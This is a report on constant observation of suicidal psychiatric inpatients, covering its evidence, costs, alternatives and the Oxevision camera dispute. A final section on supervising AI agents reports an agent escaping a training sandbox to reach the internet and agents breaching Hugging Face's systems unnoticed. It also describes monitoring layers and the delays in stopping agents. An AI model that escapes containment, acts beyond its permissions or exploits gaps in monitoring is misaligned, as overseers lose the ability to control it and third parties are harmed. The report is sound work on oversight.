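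But 11 of the 20 patients also had observers who seemed remote or unfriendly, and 11 had observers who ignored them, for instance by reading a book. Nine said this made them angry. One took the indifference as support for feeling that life was not worth living. Observation could therefore relieve or deepen a patient's despair, depending on who was on shift. Much of what patients wanted, such as a greeting or a game of cards, required kindness more than clinical training, and seven of the observers in this study were minimally trained lay workers.

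Berg, Rørtveit and Aase (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Suicidal patients’ experiences regarding their safety during psychiatric in-patient care*, a review of 20 interview studies. Patients felt safe when they had a connection with staff, protection from their impulses and some control over their situation. Of the 83 points the reviewers drew from these studies, 49 concerned connection. But the 20 studies are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because only two focused on constant observation, none had more than 24 patients, and some of the papers describe the same patients.

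Brief checks can also feel cold. In *Shared understanding of resilient practices in the context of inpatient suicide prevention*, a patient recalls staff who looked in every 15 minutes, saw that she was alive and left without asking how she was. She thought checks done this way lost their purpose. In *Adaptive capacities for safe clinical practice*, a nurse describes looking in every five minutes on a man who wanted to talk, and feeling that leaving each time was a kind of rejection. The nurse tried to get patients out of their rooms because it was easier to spend time with them elsewhere.

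Nurses' own records suggest that most observers engage with patients. Chu reports that in City-128, the large study of English wards, nurses recorded constant observation with engagement about four times as often as without it. This is compatible with the American patients' complaints, because a patient whose observer changes every two hours will have 24 spells of observation in 48 hours and may well remember a single observer who ignored them.

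A hospital cannot always provide an observer the patient knows. Some trusts now have a central team that observes patients across many wards, and NHS England's *Enhanced therapeutic observations and care (ETOC)* warns that the team's members may not know the patient or the ward. Pooling observers could save a trust money and allow it to train them better, but patients could lose some of the familiarity they value most.

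The importance of the observer also affects what researchers should study. The Academy of Consultation-Liaison Psychiatry, a professional body for psychiatrists in general hospitals, has summarised an article whose author thinks calls for more research on whether constant observation prevents suicide are misdirected. The author would prefer studies of how to do it well. Such studies could measure distress or trust, so they would be much easier to run than a trial that counts deaths. But to decide whom to observe and for how long, hospitals would still need to know how much harm observation prevents.

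### Taking responsibility away from the patient

Even a kind and attentive observer may do harm by taking over too much. Chu cites research in which nurses carried out observation because the doctor knew best, despite the patient's misgivings, and came to treat the patient more like a child than another adult. The argument that this paternalism is dangerous has four steps:

1. Under constant observation, the nurse becomes responsible for preventing the patient from doing harm.
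2. The patient no longer has to resist the urge to self-harm, and so gets less practice at resisting it.
3. Observation has to end at some point, and the patient must then manage the urge without an observer.
4. The patient may be in more danger at that point than if staff had helped them to stay in control throughout.

Staff in London similarly worried that patients could lose confidence in their ability to cope and come to depend on staff. They also thought that extra time and attention might unintentionally reward self-harm.

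The first and third steps are hard to dispute. The second depends on what happens during the observation. A patient who sits in silence near a nurse may learn nothing, but one who talks with an observer about an urge until it passes is practising a way of coping. The fourth step is a prediction about life after observation, so researchers cannot test it with interviews on the ward. They would have to follow similar patients after longer and shorter spells of observation and compare how the patients coped.

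Some evidence counts against the idea that attention is a reward. Of the 20 patients in Cardell and Pitula's study, 15 were relieved when constant observation ended, mainly because they had found it confining. People who feel that way are unlikely to harm themselves to get more of it. But these patients had been observed for two days on average, while most of the London patients had been observed for more than a week. Dependence may take longer to develop, and it may affect only some patients.

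The main reply to the paternalism argument is that some people in acute crisis cannot keep themselves safe, so they lose little by giving up control for a time. Seven of the American patients felt powerless against strong suicidal impulses, and three of them heard voices commanding them to kill themselves. They were relieved that they no longer had to rely on self-control. Someone in that state needs to survive the next few hours, and can work on coping with urges later.

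This reply justifies observation only while the crisis lasts. About half of the London staff said that constant observation works best as a short-term measure for the most severe risks. Chammas and colleagues cite guidance from Ontario, Canada, that constant observation can become counterproductive after 72 hours, which was also the typical length of a spell in the 1998 survey of English and Welsh trusts. Seventy-two hours is a sensible point at which to ask whether observation is still helping. It is not a precise limit, because the patients whom staff observe for longest are often those who are not getting better, and they might have done badly anyway. NHS England (2025) now tells hospitals to plan the step-down from the start and to reduce observation as soon as it is safe.

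Patients can also regain some control before observation ends. Staff in London described agreeing to short periods of privacy once they knew a patient well, and one patient noticed that staff gradually came to trust them. These periods give the patient some practice at being unobserved, but they carry some risk and require observers who know the patient well enough to judge it.

### Night checks and sleep

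To check at night that a patient on intermittent observation is breathing, staff may open a hatch in the door, shine a torch on the patient's face or wake them. The psychiatrist David Veale argues in *Against the stream* (2019) that these checks do more harm than good.

He first argues that night checks could make patients more vulnerable during the day by disrupting their sleep. In surveys, most psychiatric inpatients report insomnia, which they attribute to noise, light and the checks. Poor sleep makes most psychiatric disorders worse and emotions harder to control. Patients who sleep less also tend to stay in hospital longer, though this may be partly because the most severely ill patients sleep worst.

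Veale argues that night-time checks prevent few deaths, because few inpatients die by suicide at night. Of 464 inpatient suicides in the UK between 2011 and 2016, researchers knew the time of death for 338. Only 54 of these, or 16%, occurred between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., although those hours make up a third of the day. About half of the 54 patients were not on the ward, so checking their bedrooms could not have saved them.

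This part of the argument is weaker than it looks because the time of death was unknown in 126 cases. The time may be hardest to establish if someone dies overnight and staff find them in the morning. If all 126 had died at night, night-time deaths would make up 39% of the total. Night-time deaths may also be uncommon partly because the checks prevent them.

Veale also writes that 91% of inpatient suicides happen under intermittent observation. The figure matches the 113 of 124 deaths in the 2015 Inquiry report, but that report covered only patients who were under observation when they died, about 15% of all inpatient suicides. We therefore cannot assume that most patients who died at night were having regular checks, or that regular checks failed to prevent their deaths.

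Even so, Veale proposes only that staff set day and night observation separately, so that a patient they see every hour during the day might have one or two checks at night. He estimates that a trial measuring deaths would need about 250,000 patients, but a much smaller one could measure sleep and length of stay. He does not object to constant observation at night for patients at immediate risk, though he doubts that staff can reliably identify them.

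Constant observation may help some people sleep. Fourteen of the patients in Cardell and Pitula's study had been short of sleep beforehand, and eight slept better under observation. Four of the eight credited sedating medication, but two said they could relax because someone else was guarding them against their impulses. A quiet observer who stays in the room may disturb a patient less than one who opens the door every 15 minutes, but some of the London patients found it hard to sleep with anyone watching.

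### Strain on the observers

Staff told Barnicot and colleagues that constant observation was emotionally and physically draining. They had to stay alert for something that might never happen, sometimes with a patient who insulted or attacked them. One observer wanted to stay outside the room of an aggressive patient. Staff who observed someone of the opposite sex worried about being accused of misconduct, so some kept further away or left the door open. An anxious observer may therefore be slower to help in an emergency.

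Hospitals may not know how often patients attack or threaten observers. Leeds Teaching Hospitals found that staff were under-reporting incidents that took place during enhanced observation. When it replaced the written part of the form with menus and tick boxes, reports tripled, according to NHS England.

There is less direct evidence about boredom. American patients described observers who read or seemed uninterested, which suggests some were bored, but the patients could only guess what the observers felt. Staff on the London wards tried to swap places regularly so that the observer could have a cup of tea, and some said nobody should observe for more than an hour. Staff also found it helpful to talk to colleagues afterwards about what the patient had said. Conversation may therefore make observation more bearable for the observer as well as the patient.

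Nurses also resent having to carry out observation that they think is unnecessary. They felt powerless when they had to impose it and still try to keep the patient's trust. In one survey that Chu cites, 94% of nursing staff thought that doctors dominated decisions about observation. Some nurses quietly relaxed the rules to give patients more privacy. This may have been good judgement in many cases, but it meant that a patient's actual level of observation could depend on who was on duty.

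Disagreements among staff can affect patients. In one London case, some staff wanted to keep a patient under constant observation, while others thought this was perpetuating the behaviour the team was trying to stop. Another patient noticed that some nurses did not bother with the observation half the time, and found the conflict between the nurses upsetting.

It is much less clear whether constant observation causes burnout. Burnout is a lasting state of exhaustion and detachment from work, which researchers measure with questionnaires. A nurse can find a task stressful or intensely dislike it without being burnt out, so these interviews are not evidence of burnout.

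Evidence on sickness absence is more direct but disputed. Barnicot and colleagues cite earlier work linking constant observation to more staff sickness, while Chu describes a debate about whether the two are related. On one acute ward, sickness absence fell after staff cut back on observation, but the ward had also changed its management, communication and activities for patients. Comparisons between wards are unreliable here too, because a ward with very disturbed patients will probably have more observation and more exhausted staff. Researchers could learn more by comparing colleagues on the same ward who do different amounts of observation. Many staff find constant observation stressful, but we don't yet know whether it makes them ill.

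### Observation as protection against blame

Fear of blame gives staff a reason to continue observation after the patient no longer needs it. In Barnicot and colleagues' interviews, one member of staff spoke of having to "cover our backs" and said this sometimes influenced their decisions. Others said anxious colleagues allowed patients less privacy. Staff rarely have to explain an unnecessary week of observation, but if a patient dies soon after it ends, the nurse or doctor who ended it may have to defend the decision at an inquest.

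Chu cites a study in which doctors on weekend duty were usually unwilling to take responsibility for ending observation, so patients generally had to wait until the regular ward doctor returned. A patient who recovered on Friday night could therefore spend two more days under observation.

Hospitals have similar incentives. Veale's colleagues widely believed that night checks persist because institutions fear criticism from a coroner or regulator, and because following a policy is the best defence against a negligence claim. A signed record of checks helps a hospital defend itself whether or not the checks made anyone safer.

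Slemon, Jenkins and Bungay (2017) argue in *Safety in psychiatric inpatient care* that psychiatric hospitals value safety so highly that staff come to see restrictive practices as necessary and stop asking whether they work. They also describe the moral distress nurses feel when they have to act against their own sense of what is right. But some of their evidence concerns seclusion, in which staff lock a patient alone in a room. In one study they cite, 87% of the nurses had regrets about secluding patients, although nearly half thought it made patients feel safe and relieved. Nurses may feel less torn about sitting with a patient than about locking one up, so we cannot assume that as many regret constant observation.

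It is also hard to tell whether staff are protecting themselves or the patient, because a nurse who fears an inquest usually fears the patient's death as well, and both fears lead to caution. Staff in London said, however, that the cost of temporary observers could put pressure on ward managers to reduce observation. A hospital can therefore observe some patients for too long because staff fear blame, and others too briefly because it cannot afford enough observers.

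### What one round-the-clock post costs

To keep one patient under constant observation, a hospital must fill 168 hours a week. A full-time NHS employee works 37.5 hours, so the post takes

$$\frac{168}{37.5} = 4.48$$

full-time staff, before any allowance for leave or sickness. If staff spend a fifth of their paid time on leave, off sick or in training, the hospital needs 4.48 ÷ 0.8, or 5.6. A patient who needs two observers at all times would take up 11.2 full-time staff, which could be a large part of a ward's nursing team.

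Lambert and colleagues costed observation in 2013–14 at £16.07 an hour for a support worker and £21.51 for a nurse. Managers told them informally that support workers did about two-thirds of it, which gives an average of £17.88 an hour. At that rate, 72 hours of constant observation cost nearly £1,300, a week about £3,000 and a year about £157,000. It would cost more today because wages have risen.

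Lambert and colleagues found that the secure wards they studied provided 85,947 hours of constant observation in a year, so on average nearly ten of roughly 280 patients were under observation at any given time. They put the total cost at £1.8 million, although their estimates for the separate units add up to £1.87 million. The true cost could be somewhat higher or lower, because the records did not show who had done the observing.

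A few patients accounted for much of this cost. In the high secure hospital, 56 people were constantly observed at some point during the year, but five of them took up 54% of the hours, and one was observed for the entire year. The other units had a similar pattern. A single admission can therefore add more than £100,000 to a hospital's annual costs, and better care for two or three patients could save more than trying to shorten everyone's observation.

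### Spending across the NHS

In a 2008 analysis cited by Lambert and colleagues, Flood, Bowers and Parkin estimated that observation cost the NHS £80 million a year, including £35 million for constant observation. This is the usual national estimate, but it covers acute psychiatric wards for adults, so it is a poor guide to what the whole NHS spends now that general hospitals use observation widely.

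Constant observation is also often said to take up to 20% of the nursing budget. Barnicot and colleagues apply this figure to the whole United States, but Lambert and colleagues describe it as an upper figure for a single hospital, which is much more plausible.

More recent figures come from individual trusts. Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals' *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) reports that the trust spent £1.908 million on temporary staff for one-to-one observation in 2024–25. Gloucestershire Health and Care NHS Trust's *Freedom of Information Request* (2026) estimates about £156,000 for three months, or roughly £620,000 a year if that period was typical.

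| Where | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| NHS, 2008 estimate | All special observation on acute psychiatric wards | £80 million a year |
| NHS, 2008 estimate | Constant observation only | £35 million a year |
| Secure wards of one trust, 2013–14 (Lambert and colleagues) | Constant observation by any staff | £1.8 million a year |
| Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals, 2024–25 | One-to-one observation by temporary staff | £1.9 million a year |
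| Gloucestershire Health and Care NHS Trust, reported in 2026 | One-to-one observation by temporary staff | £156,000 in three months |

The last two figures leave out permanent staff, who may do much of the observing. A trust could lower its figure by hiring permanent observers, even if it observed as many patients and spent as much on observing them.

Staff hours are easier to compare than costs. In NHS England's *Why I'm championing enhanced therapeutic observations and care (ETOC)*, Chris Morley, chief nurse at Sheffield Teaching Hospitals, writes that the trust was using between 9,000 and 10,000 hours of temporary staff time a month for enhanced care, enough to fill about 13 posts around the clock. Even at the 2013–14 rates, those hours would cost about £2 million a year, and about 20 trusts with the same usage would together exceed the old national estimate of £35 million. Sheffield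 is a large trust and has since reduced these hours, so we should not extrapolate its figures to the whole country, but they suggest that the old estimate is far too low for today's hospitals.

NHS England wants trusts to keep better records. Its data guide sets out ten measures, covering hours of observation, numbers of patients and incidents, but none records spending. One measure is the number of observation hours that a hospital needed but could not fill. This matters because a trust that cannot find observers will appear to spend less, even though patients have gone without observation that staff thought they needed.

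Nobody knows how much harm constant observation prevents, so its value for money is uncertain. Suppose, optimistically, that a 72-hour spell halved a patient's risk of suicide for the whole admission. If 43 in 10,000 patients would otherwise die, as in the high-risk groups that Large and colleagues studied, a hospital would have to observe about 465 patients to prevent one death, at a cost of about £600,000 in 2013–14 prices. At the average inpatient rate of 5.7 in 10,000, it would have to observe about 3,500, at a cost of £4.5 million. These figures exclude the injuries that observation might prevent, the distress it causes, and the care observers could have given other patients in that time.

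## What hospitals have tried instead

Hospitals have mostly tried to reduce the need for constant observation by removing hazards from wards, assigning staff to areas instead of individual patients, spending more time on conversation and activities, and letting nurses end observation sooner. Self-harm fell in many of these projects, but researchers usually compared a ward only with its own past, and most controlled trials found no significant reduction. The evidence for cameras and sensors is also weak, and some patients and families want hospitals to stop using them.

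Many of the schemes have had little testing. A 2020 review covered 24 studies of attempts to improve constant observation or reduce its use on adult psychiatric wards. Eight of the studies did not evaluate the change they described. The other 16 evaluated 13 schemes, and over half of these schemes had some positive effect on constant observation. Only one study recorded what patients thought. Every scheme targeted mental health nurses, although healthcare assistants do much of the observing and doctors often decide when it ends.

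### Making the ward safer

Removing a hazard from a ward protects every patient there, including those staff wrongly consider low-risk. It also works at night and when the observer is distracted. Similarly, restricting what an AI agent can access works when nobody is watching it.

The best-known evidence comes from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, where staff used a checklist to find and fix hazards on mental health wards. In 2012 Watts and colleagues reported that suicides on these wards had fallen from 2.64 to 0.87 per 100,000 admissions, a drop of 67%. (The British rate of 57 per 100,000 is not comparable, because it includes patients who died while on leave.) The study had no comparison group, so other improvements in care may explain part of the fall.

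Safer buildings can't protect patients who have left the ward, and about half of British inpatients who die by suicide are on agreed leave at the time. Changes to a building can also create new risks. The Lampard Inquiry's *Opening Statement of Counsel to the Inquiry* (2026) summarises the evidence of Louise Borton, a nurse who has managed wards in Essex. She thought that moving patients from dormitories to single rooms had improved privacy, dignity and safety. But staff and other patients are less likely to notice that something is wrong when a patient is behind the door of a single room.

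### Watching areas of the ward

In zonal nursing, staff watch parts of the ward instead of particular patients. In the medium-secure service Chu describes, staff locked the highest-risk areas when nobody needed them and stood in the corridor outside while patients used them. Some staff were always present in the communal areas. Staff still used individual observation, but as little as possible.

The service also held daily meetings where patients and staff planned activities together. Activities had been available before, but staff now had time to join in, and far more patients took part. Staff approached reluctant patients and offered them something else. Within a few months, adverse incidents, injuries, self-harm and violence had all fallen significantly.

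Zonal nursing needs fewer staff because one person in a corridor can cover several patients, while constant observation needs at least one observer per patient. But a nurse in the corridor is further from each patient, and locking rooms restricts everyone on the ward, including low-risk patients who want time alone. The service introduced the zones, locked doors and activities together, so we cannot tell which of them made patients safer.

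### Spending the time on conversation and activity

The Refocusing project went further and aimed to replace observation with other kinds of care. Dodds and Bowles described it in a 2001 case study of one acute ward that had routinely used a lot of observation. Nurses cut back on observation and used the time for activities, individual conversations and working out with patients what else might help them. Self-harm, violence, absconding and staff sickness all fell significantly, though the study had no control group. Dodds and Bowles thought the particular activities mattered less than what they called the "gift of time".

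Over a year, the City Nurse project tried to change how two acute wards worked. Experienced nurses joined the wards as researchers and role models. They supported the managers, taught staff about the causes of conflict, improved handovers and encouraged nurses to reflect on how they treated patients. Self-harm, aggression, absconding and intermittent observation all fell significantly, but the wards used as much constant observation as before. The project therefore provides evidence about better-run wards, but little about what happens when a ward gives up constant observation.

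A later test of the same approach was less convincing. In 2008 Bowers and colleagues reported results from three acute wards, and this time they also collected data from control wards. The three wards improved compared with their own past, but the effect disappeared once the researchers took the control wards into account.

Bowers then developed a broader model called Safewards, in which observation is one of several ways staff respond to conflict. In this model, conflict can arise from the staff team, the building, the hospital's rules, the patients' own difficulties, relations between patients, or life outside the hospital. The programme based on it has ten parts. In one, staff and patients agree on what they expect of each other, and in another, nurses plan how to support a patient who is about to receive bad news.

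Bowers and colleagues tested Safewards in a randomised trial on 31 wards in 15 hospitals, published in 2015. The control wards instead received a programme to improve staff health. Relative to the control wards, conflict on the Safewards wards fell by 15% (margin of error 6% to 24%). Containment, which includes restraint, seclusion, forced medication and observation, fell by 26% (margin of error 10% to 34%).

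The Safewards trial is the strongest evidence for any of these programmes, but its measure of conflict covers everything from breaking ward rules to violence and self-harm. Nawaz and colleagues list it among the trials that found no significant reduction in self-harm, and it was the only one of their 23 studies they rated as strong. Safewards therefore seems to make wards calmer and less coercive, but it may not prevent self-harm, the harm that most often leads to constant observation.

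Hospitals can also treat the patient's urge to self-harm directly. The most common method in the review was dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to tolerate distress and manage strong emotions. Seven of the eight studies of it reported a significant reduction in self-harm, but Nawaz and colleagues rated six of those seven as weak and the other as moderate. The therapy usually takes months, and many patients leave hospital sooner.

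### Ending observation sooner

Patients may stay under observation longer than necessary because nobody on duty is willing to end it. One remedy is to give nurses more authority over observation. In the Refocusing project, nurses gradually took charge of it after discussions with psychiatrists and managers. They reviewed patients often and lowered the level of observation when a patient improved.

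Scottish guidance recommended a more cautious version, in which the whole team still decides but plans ahead. The team writes down which changes in the patient's behaviour would justify less observation, and what staff should do when they see those changes. Before a weekend, it also agrees on the circumstances in which staff may reduce observation without waiting for the regular doctor.

Over time, one acute ward that followed this guidance more closely placed fewer patients on high levels of observation, and for shorter periods. Decisions also depended less on doctors. But some nurses were reluctant to take part, particularly in decisions to reduce observation. The researchers thought these nurses were worried about being held responsible, or saw the decision as a doctor's job. Allowing nurses to end observation may therefore change little unless they expect the hospital to support them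 if a reasonable decision turns out badly.

Having enough qualified staff may also help. Chu cites an analysis of City-128 data in which shifts with more qualified nurses used less constant and intermittent observation. Experienced nurses may be better at calming patients or more confident about managing without observation. But a ward with many disturbed patients may also have trouble keeping qualified nurses, so we can't be sure that hiring more of them would reduce observation.

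Another approach is a level of observation between constant and intermittent. An American hospital developed two such arrangements. One was for patients at risk of self-harm who had come to trust the staff. The patient agreed to share responsibility for staying safe and to talk to a named nurse about distressing thoughts, and a nurse was available at all times. This gives the patient practice at asking for help, which constant observation may not. A patient who says nothing may be coping well or hiding a crisis, so the arrangement's safety depends on how well the nurse knows them.

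The other arrangement was for patients at risk of violence. They could stay in their rooms with the door closed, away from noise and other people, while a nurse nearby listened for signs of agitation. When they came out, the nurse set limits and dealt with anything likely to provoke them. Listening alone would be a poor way to protect someone from self-harm, which can happen quietly. The hospital reported improvements in its use of seclusion and restraint, and staff felt safer, but it had not fully evaluated whether patients did better.

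### Why a fall in self-harm does not show that observation was harmful

In Refocusing, self-harm fell when the ward used less constant observation, but the ward changed several things at once, so the fall does not show that observation had been causing self-harm. Suppose a ward has 20 incidents of self-harm a month. It starts an activity programme that prevents eight of them and cuts constant observation, which leads to three more. Incidents fall by 25%, to 15 a month, even though cutting observation made patients less safe. Recorded self-harm may also fall because fewer observers are there to notice minor incidents, or because the project began after an unusually bad period.

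The 23 studies in Nawaz and colleagues' review show how much a study's design may matter. The table sorts them by design and leaves out two before-and-after studies that collected self-harm data but did not report the results. A few of the studies measured suicidal thoughts as well as self-harm.

| Design | Studies reporting results | Significant reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | 12 | 12 |
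| Repeated measurements over time | 1 | 1 |
| Controlled trial without random assignment | 2 | 0 |
| Randomised trial | 6 | 2 |

All 12 before-and-after studies that reported a result found an improvement, but only two of the eight controlled trials did. This does not prove that the other programmes failed, because the trials tested different treatments and some may have been too small to detect a real benefit. But it is suspicious that all 12 before-and-after results were positive. Some of these wards would probably have improved anyway, and researchers may be less inclined to publish this kind of study if nothing changed.

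Hospitals could learn more about a promising programme without denying it to anyone. Christl Donnelly, a statistician who gave evidence to the Lampard Inquiry (2026), described trials in which one group receives the new programme soon and the other receives it later. If a hospital chose at random which wards went first, the wards still waiting would show what happens without the programme. To find out whether observation itself does harm, some wards would also have to add activities while keeping their usual level of observation.

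### Cameras and sensors

Cameras could let fewer staff keep track of more patients. Wards have used closed-circuit television, cameras worn by staff, and sensors that detect movement or vital signs. In 2024 Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of surveillance technology on mental health wards. Any effects on outcomes such as self-harm and violence were weak or inconsistent, and researchers in five of the studies declared a conflict of interest.

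Oxevision, the most disputed of these systems in Britain, uses a camera in the patient's bedroom to monitor movement and unusual activity and to measure pulse and breathing from a distance. It can also alert staff. According to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*, half of England's mental health trusts have used it. Its maker, LIO, was originally called Oxehealth.

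The Lampard Inquiry asked Donnelly and her Oxford colleague Maria Christodoulou to assess 45 papers on the system. None described a randomised trial on a mental health ward. The statisticians concluded that the evidence gave "only limited and cautious support" for using Oxevision and similar systems on such wards. They thought the technology was feasible, but saw no strong independent evidence that it made patients safer, that patients found it acceptable or that it was worth the money. Some of the papers estimated its economic value, but those estimates depend on assumptions about its effects.

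In an early study from Coventry and Warwickshire, researchers compared incidents involving 31 patients in a men's psychiatric intensive care unit in the 12 months before and after the hospital installed the system in 12 bedrooms. Assaults fell, and so did the use of fast-acting sedatives after assaults. Assaults in bedrooms, where the cameras were, also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. The study had no control group, and the researchers could not adjust for differences between the patients admitted in the two years. Donnelly and Christodoulou thought the study was a useful starting point but deserved little weight as evidence.

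Two of its authors worked for Oxehealth, and someone else from the company helped compile and analyse the data. Donnelly stressed that she was not accusing anyone of misconduct, and said that drug companies often take part in good studies of their own products. But medical trials have safeguards against bias, such as publishing the analysis plan before researchers see the data, or giving the data to a statistician who does not know which group received the treatment.

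Hospitals could run a trial of Oxevision by randomly assigning patients, rooms or whole wards to use it. The researchers would first have to decide whether it should add to visits by staff or replace some of them. This choice matters because a nurse who can confirm by camera that a sleeping patient is breathing might not need to shine a torch in the patient's face. But a patient could be worse off if the camera replaced a visit in which a nurse would have talked to them.

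### The dispute over Oxevision

Laura Cozens, head of patient safety at LIO, told the Lampard Inquiry that the system had been critical in preventing serious incidents, including falls on a dementia ward. She said that in 1,774 incidents it had helped staff respond to patients who could otherwise have come to serious harm, and that it freed up time staff would have spent on paperwork. She accepted that it might not suit everyone, and answered "Possibly, yes" when counsel asked whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy.

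The system may well have prevented injuries in some of those incidents, but the figure does not show how many patients would have been harmed without it. It would also help to know how many alerts were false and how many incidents the system missed.

Patients and families object that the camera watches patients in the only fairly private space they have. The 27-year-old who died on an Essex ward in 2022 had an illness that made her afraid of being spied on. Her mother, one of those who object, told the Inquiry that the camera had contributed to her daughter's paranoia, and that there was no clear record that her daughter had understood the system or agreed to it. For a patient like this, a camera could worsen the distress that makes observation necessary.

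Families also say that staff relied on the system and then did not respond to it. The 16-year-old who died in 2021 had a plan that called for constant observation when she was alone. A lawyer for families said that staff had muted alerts before her death and left her alone for nearly 30 minutes. EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* reports testimony that staff muted alerts or turned them down on other occasions. Staff may be tempted to do this if most alerts turn out to be harmless. An alert also helps only if someone is free to answer it, so a camera does not solve understaffing.

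According to the same report, five patients monitored by Oxevision at the Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years. This does not show that the system contributed to their deaths, just as deaths under constant observation do not show that observation is useless. The muted alerts are better evidence against the system because they show how its protection can fail in practice.

Hospitals disagree about whether to use Oxevision. The Lampard Inquiry called witnesses from two trusts outside Essex. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys has installed it on many of its wards, while Leicestershire Partnership tried it and decided not to adopt it more widely. Staff in Essex have criticised it. Borton said it had "negatively impacted inpatient mental health care", and another ward manager said she had not received training in it straight away.

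The Essex trust changed its policy in 2026 after a patient's complaint. Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), a campaign group's account, cites the trust's board minutes, which the Inquiry has published. The board considered pausing the system or keeping it with immediate controls. The trust now leaves it switched off unless the patient gives informed consent. This partly addresses the privacy objection, although some acutely ill patients cannot give informed consent, and others may feel they have little choice.

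### The Lampard Inquiry and interim recommendations

In December 2025, lawyers for families and campaigners asked the Lampard Inquiry to recommend, before its final report, an end to the use of Oxevision in patients' bedrooms. The inquiry's chair, Baroness Kate Lampard, replied that she wanted more evidence first but would not hesitate to make an interim recommendation if she thought one necessary.

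The Inquiry then examined the system at hearings in July 2026. Counsel's opening statement listed six concerns from earlier evidence. Four were whether the Essex trust used Oxevision for its stated purpose, whether patients had properly consented, whether the system could lead to more self-harm, and whether wards were quietly using the cameras in place of staff or in-person checks. The other two were training and oversight, and compliance with data protection law. Lawyers for Stop Oxevision have separately asked the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law, to investigate.

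The Lampard Inquiry began a further hearing on 5 October. It covered observation, technology and resuscitation, and the chair would hear evidence about hospitals outside Essex where appropriate, according to the inquiry's *October 2026 Hearing* (2026). On 20 October Peter Mant, who represents more than 70 bereaved families, asked the chair to recommend suspending Oxevision, arguing that staff had used remote monitoring in place of visits. Brenda Campbell, for other families, asked for an end to its use in bedrooms and on wards. The National Survivor User Network, a mental health charity run by people who have used services, had already called for hospitals everywhere to stop using it immediately in *the Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech* (2026).

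The chair had not yet made a decision when the lawyers made these requests. Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026) reports that she would make interim recommendations on any issue that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety". If she concluded that wards were using Oxevision to replace visits, she could reasonably recommend suspending it under that standard, even though nobody has shown that it causes deaths. She could also let hospitals keep it for patients who agree to it, provided staff still make their usual checks in person.

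## How people supervise AI agents, and how well they do it

Hospitals still disagree about whether a camera can replace a visit from a nurse, but AI companies already leave most of the continuous watching to software, which alerts a person when an agent seems to be doing something wrong. People still approve some actions in advance and can usually stop a running agent. However, companies have discovered some unauthorised actions only months later, and OpenAI once took hours to stop an agent that its staff knew about within 15 minutes. It is hard to say how well people review agents' actions, because most available figures count approvals and don't measure whether they were right.

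### Supervision by users

Most people who supervise an agent are using it for their own work. Claude Code, for example, is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software. By default, users must approve its actions one at a time, according to notes on Anthropic's research at jc-aiwiki. They can instead let every action through or choose "auto mode", in which a separate automated check decides which actions may go ahead.

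A user who stops approving individual actions can still watch the agent and interrupt it. This often takes little time, since the median turn (the agent's work between one message from the user and the next) lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and OpenAI now describes models that work on their own for days or weeks. Few users will watch a screen for that long, so they tend to check on long tasks only occasionally.

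### Supervision inside the laboratories

AI laboratories run far more agents than their staff could watch. Some agents help staff with their work. Others are in training, where a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and learns from the results, or in evaluations, where researchers test what it can do.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of automated monitoring that come before any human response. The first layer uses probes to inspect the model's internal activity. In the second, another model reviews the agent's behaviour, and the last two investigate anything suspicious in more depth. A person therefore sees only a small, selected part of what the agents do.

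OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response when the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is sensible because staff don't have to prove that something is wrong before they stop an agent. But OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert itself, so an agent could continue for about an hour even if everyone met their targets.

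OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models it covers. Before August 2026, the company applied it only to the work it considered riskiest, not to every training run in which a model could use tools.

### Stopping an agent

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet from a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

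The monitors worked reasonably well in this case, and someone responded quickly, but staff could not stop the agent as soon as they acknowledged the alert. If they had been able to, it would have been online for about 15 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours.

OpenAI paused all training and testing of its most capable models after the incident, and has since described a better way to stop them. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's more detailed *Control Room* says the system connects every research job that runs a model, and also stops output if it breaks down.

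According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), the monitors tell the system which job should stop, and the system then refuses the agent's next call to its model. This can take up to 35 seconds because the computers store permissions for a short time before checking them again. OpenAI has also cut its training environments off from the internet. A Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), says that a job now stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has got online.

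The 35 seconds start only when a person or one of the monitors decides to intervene. In the September incident, the monitors took 12 minutes to raise the alert, over 20 times as long. An agent can also do a lot in 35 seconds, and stopping it doesn't recall messages it has sent or restore files it has deleted.

### Actions that nobody noticed in time

Being able to halt an agent quickly doesn't help if nobody knows that something is wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert only on 19 July, and a day later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

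OpenAI's technical report on the breach disclosed that one of its teams had seen some of the earlier activity. On several occasions, including in late May, the team noticed agents communicating through a message board but decided not to intervene or tell anyone more senior. More monitoring would not have prevented this mistake, because the team already had the information and did not think it was serious enough to act on.

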